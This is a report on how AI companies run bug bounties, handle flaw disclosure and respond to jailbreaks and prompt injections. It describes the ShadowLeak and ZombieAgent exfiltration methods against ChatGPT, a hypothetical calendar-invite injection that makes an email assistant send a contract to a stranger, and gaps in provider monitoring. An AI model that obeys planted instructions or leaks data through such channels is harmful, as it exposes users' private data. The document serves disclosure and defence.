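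Anthropic limits its public bounty to infrastructure and code, so a researcher who used an injection to make Claude Code run a command without permission would presumably have to report the missing permission check. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) covers universal jailbreaks that extract detailed answers about biological threats and gives accepted researchers free access to the latest model and filters.

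Google's AI bug bounty rules are easy to misread because they treat prompt injections differently depending on whom they affect. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says that prompt injections are out of scope, but Génération-NT's *IA : un bug bounty de Google avec jusqu'à 30 000 $* gives an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door as an example of what Google wants reported. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* made the same distinction, covering injections that affected a victim but not jailbreaks in the user's own session.

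The companies have a reasonable argument for drawing this line. Google thinks content problems need long-term work across several disciplines, which paying for a single report doesn't suit. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* explains that OpenAI's safety bounty likewise covers only problems that engineers can fix with clear steps. But someone who finds a jailbreak that writes convincing scam letters may have no paid way to report it, and may publish it for attention instead.

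Since October 2026, Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* has paid only a tenth of the full award for incomplete reports. A complete report of the most serious kind of code injection earns $30,000 and an incomplete one $3,000. Before the change, even a low-quality report of such a flaw earned $10,000. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product in which Aim Labs found EchoLeak, has had less bounty coverage. Microsoft opened the product's dedicated bounty only to participants in a hacking event, from 17 February to 18 March 2026, though other reports may qualify under its standard award policy.

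Most researchers receive far less than the advertised maximum. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026), Microsoft paid just over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports across all its products in the year to June, an average of about $7,900 each. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only AI event where researchers earned over $400,000 for more than 70 reports, an average of roughly $5,700 each.

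The rules also affect when researchers look for weaknesses. OpenAI plans bonus pools for researchers who test newly launched features. Anthropic classes products in preview or beta as non-core for their first month, which presumably lowers the reward when outsiders have had the least time to examine those products.

### Legal protection and shared reports

Researchers who test a company's product without an agreement may break its terms of service, lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that the reporting of flaws in AI lags far behind that in software security. It proposes standard flaw reports with rules for researchers, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour (a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules), and a system for passing reports to everyone a flaw may affect.

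Companies have since adopted parts of this. In its public policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to take legal action over good-faith research. But Anthropic alone decides what counts as good faith, and no company can promise that a prosecutor or another firm won't take legal action. The policy also excludes jailbreaks, which researchers must send to a different address, so it is unclear whether people who report jailbreaks have the same protection.

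OpenAI's safety bounty comes closer to the broad scope that Longpre and colleagues want, and Microsoft accepts reports of harmful content but doesn't usually pay for them. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that Google will automatically publish reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn at least $10,000, no sooner than 30 days after the repair. Google exempts some events and grants that involve unreleased products, and lets researchers remain anonymous.

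Sharing reports between companies has proved harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all four companies, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. The agreement does little for independent researchers or small companies outside the group. Anthropic's public policy allows researchers to report similar flaws to other organisations, but its jailbreak programme requires a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has already fixed. A participant whose method also works on a competitor's model needs Anthropic's consent before warning that competitor.

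Anthropic has good reason to fear misuse, because a published method for getting answers about biological weapons could help people who want to build them. This is a strong argument against publishing the method, but it applies only weakly to warning the other developers privately. Standing permission to give such warnings would protect more users at little extra risk.

### Floods of poor reports

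Companies that invite more reports also have more to review. Google receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, partly because AI agents now write them. On 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) quotes Google's explanation that automated submissions were increasing and the vast majority of them were invalid. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had ended their bounty in January.

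Bounty platforms report similar growth. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) says that reports to HackerOne rose 22% between the second and third quarters of 2026. HackenProof, which specialises in cryptocurrency, received about 6,100 a month in the third quarter, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025. Most of these reports concern conventional software rather than AI features. By comparison, OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 flaws in almost three years, about a dozen a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

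In response, HackerOne now checks researchers' identities and lets AI agents close obvious spam and duplicates. Anthropic may close AI-written reports that come without a working demonstration. The developers of Firedancer, software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, make researchers destroy one unit of the currency for every report they want considered for a bounty. This deters spam, but an honest researcher also pays when a finding turns out to be a duplicate.

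HackenProof says its AI handles 70% of submissions without a person. At that rate, a company with 1,000 reports a month would have 300 left to read. At 20 minutes each, that would take 100 hours instead of 333. But if 50 of the 1,000 were genuine and the AI wrongly closed one in ten of those, the company would miss five real weaknesses a month. Rereading a random tenth of the closed reports would catch one of these every two months on average. Letting researchers appeal is probably a better safeguard, since they know which reports are theirs and have a reason to object.

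### From a report to a repair

If a researcher reports that a calendar invitation can make the email assistant send a contract to a stranger, the company responds in six steps.

1. **Confirm.** An engineer repeats the attack on a test account with the same version of the product. Microsoft asks researchers for the conversation's identifier, which makes this easier.
2. **Contain.** The company switches off the action or the source, for example by stopping the assistant from sending attachments to new addresses or from reading outside invitations. It chooses whichever switch stops the attack with the least disruption, then reruns the attack to check.
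3. **Search the logs.** Analysts look for earlier use, going back to the day the path first existed.
4. **Repair.** The engineers fix the cause, using whichever of the available repairs suits it.
5. **Retest.** The red team checks that the repair works and adds the attack to the regression set. The company then restores the function it switched off.
6. **Notify.** The company tells the researcher, the users whose data left, and any supplier or other company with the same weakness.

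Developers can contain a weakness quickly only if they released the system with switches to turn off individual features. If they have to write and release new code to disable one tool, the product may stay open to attack for days. Some notifications may also be due before the repair is finished. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach of personal data to tell the regulator.

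Analysts should search the logs for the action rather than the attacker's wording, because the next attacker will use different words. In this case, they could look for attachments that went to unfamiliar addresses soon after the assistant read an outside invitation. Some matches will come from researchers. Anthropic makes researchers add their username to each request, and Microsoft asks them to put "MSOBB" in their account names. Analysts still have to check who is behind a labelled account, since a criminal could copy the label.

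Two related flaws in ChatGPT show how long repairs can take and why retesting a fix matters. The security company Radware reported the first, ShadowLeak, to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. An outsider could email hidden instructions to a user. When the user asked ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to go through their mailbox, the feature would follow those instructions, put personal details into a web address on the outsider's server and open it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August and marked the report as resolved on 3 September.

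The repair stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a web address. Later that month, Radware reported ZombieAgent, an attack that supplied a ready-made address for each character. ChatGPT could spell out the stolen data by opening these addresses in order, without changing any of them. OpenAI fixed this in December, six months after the first report. A retest after the August repair might have found the second flaw if it had checked whether any information could leak through the choice of address, rather than whether the original attack still worked.

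### Blocking a family of jailbreaks from one example

Retraining a model can take weeks, so companies also need a faster way to respond to a new jailbreak. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues accept that some jailbreaks will get through and propose blocking similar ones as soon as the first appears. A language model writes many variants of the observed jailbreak, a step the paper calls proliferation. Engineers use these variants to train a filter that checks users' messages.

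Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the variants, and training a filter worked best. After seeing one example of each jailbreak strategy, the filter reduced the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks less like the examples by a factor of more than 15. Those reductions would lower a 60% success rate to below 0.25% and 4%, respectively. The quality of the model that wrote the variants and the number it wrote affected the results considerably.

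The method helps only after the company has noticed the first example. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty is partly meant to solve this problem, since its stated aims include testing whether Anthropic's monitoring detects jailbreaks and giving people one legitimate place to report those already in circulation. Speed also matters, because a filter that arrives an hour later is too late to stop a criminal who needs a single answer, though it could stop most of a scam that needs thousands of letters.

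Later experiments with related defences give mixed support. The *PIPETTE* study found that training on more varied attacks produced a stronger defence, which fits Peng and colleagues' emphasis on good variants. But adaptive attackers still often succeeded against the specially trained Gemini 2.5 and against the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested. None of these experiments tested rapid response itself, in which the defender can update the filter after each successful attack. But they suggest that a company should expect to repeat the process many times rather than block a family of attacks permanently.

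### What monitoring misses

Some attacks leave nothing unusual to find. In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not have seen the transfer in its own network logs. The record of a jailbreak may look like a conversation about homework, and the harm happens elsewhere. An attack that changes one figure in a summary involves no unusual tool use, and the user may never compare the summary with the original.

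An AI provider also may not be allowed to search all its logs for past uses of a flaw. Contracts with business customers often prevent it from storing or reading their conversations, and privacy law limits what it may do with the rest. If a provider can inspect 60% of its traffic and an attacker has used a flaw five times at random, the chance that it can't see any of those uses is only 1%. For a single use, the chance is 40%. These chances are higher if the attacker prefers business accounts, as someone stealing contracts will, because those accounts are the most likely to be closed to inspection. When the provider can't search a customer's logs, it should give the customer a description of the attack so that the customer can search them.

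Finally, a developer can't see what people do with copies of an open model on their own computers. It can't close their accounts, update their filters or count their attempts. Attackers can also practise on their copy, so the provider of a hosted product may see only the attempt that works.
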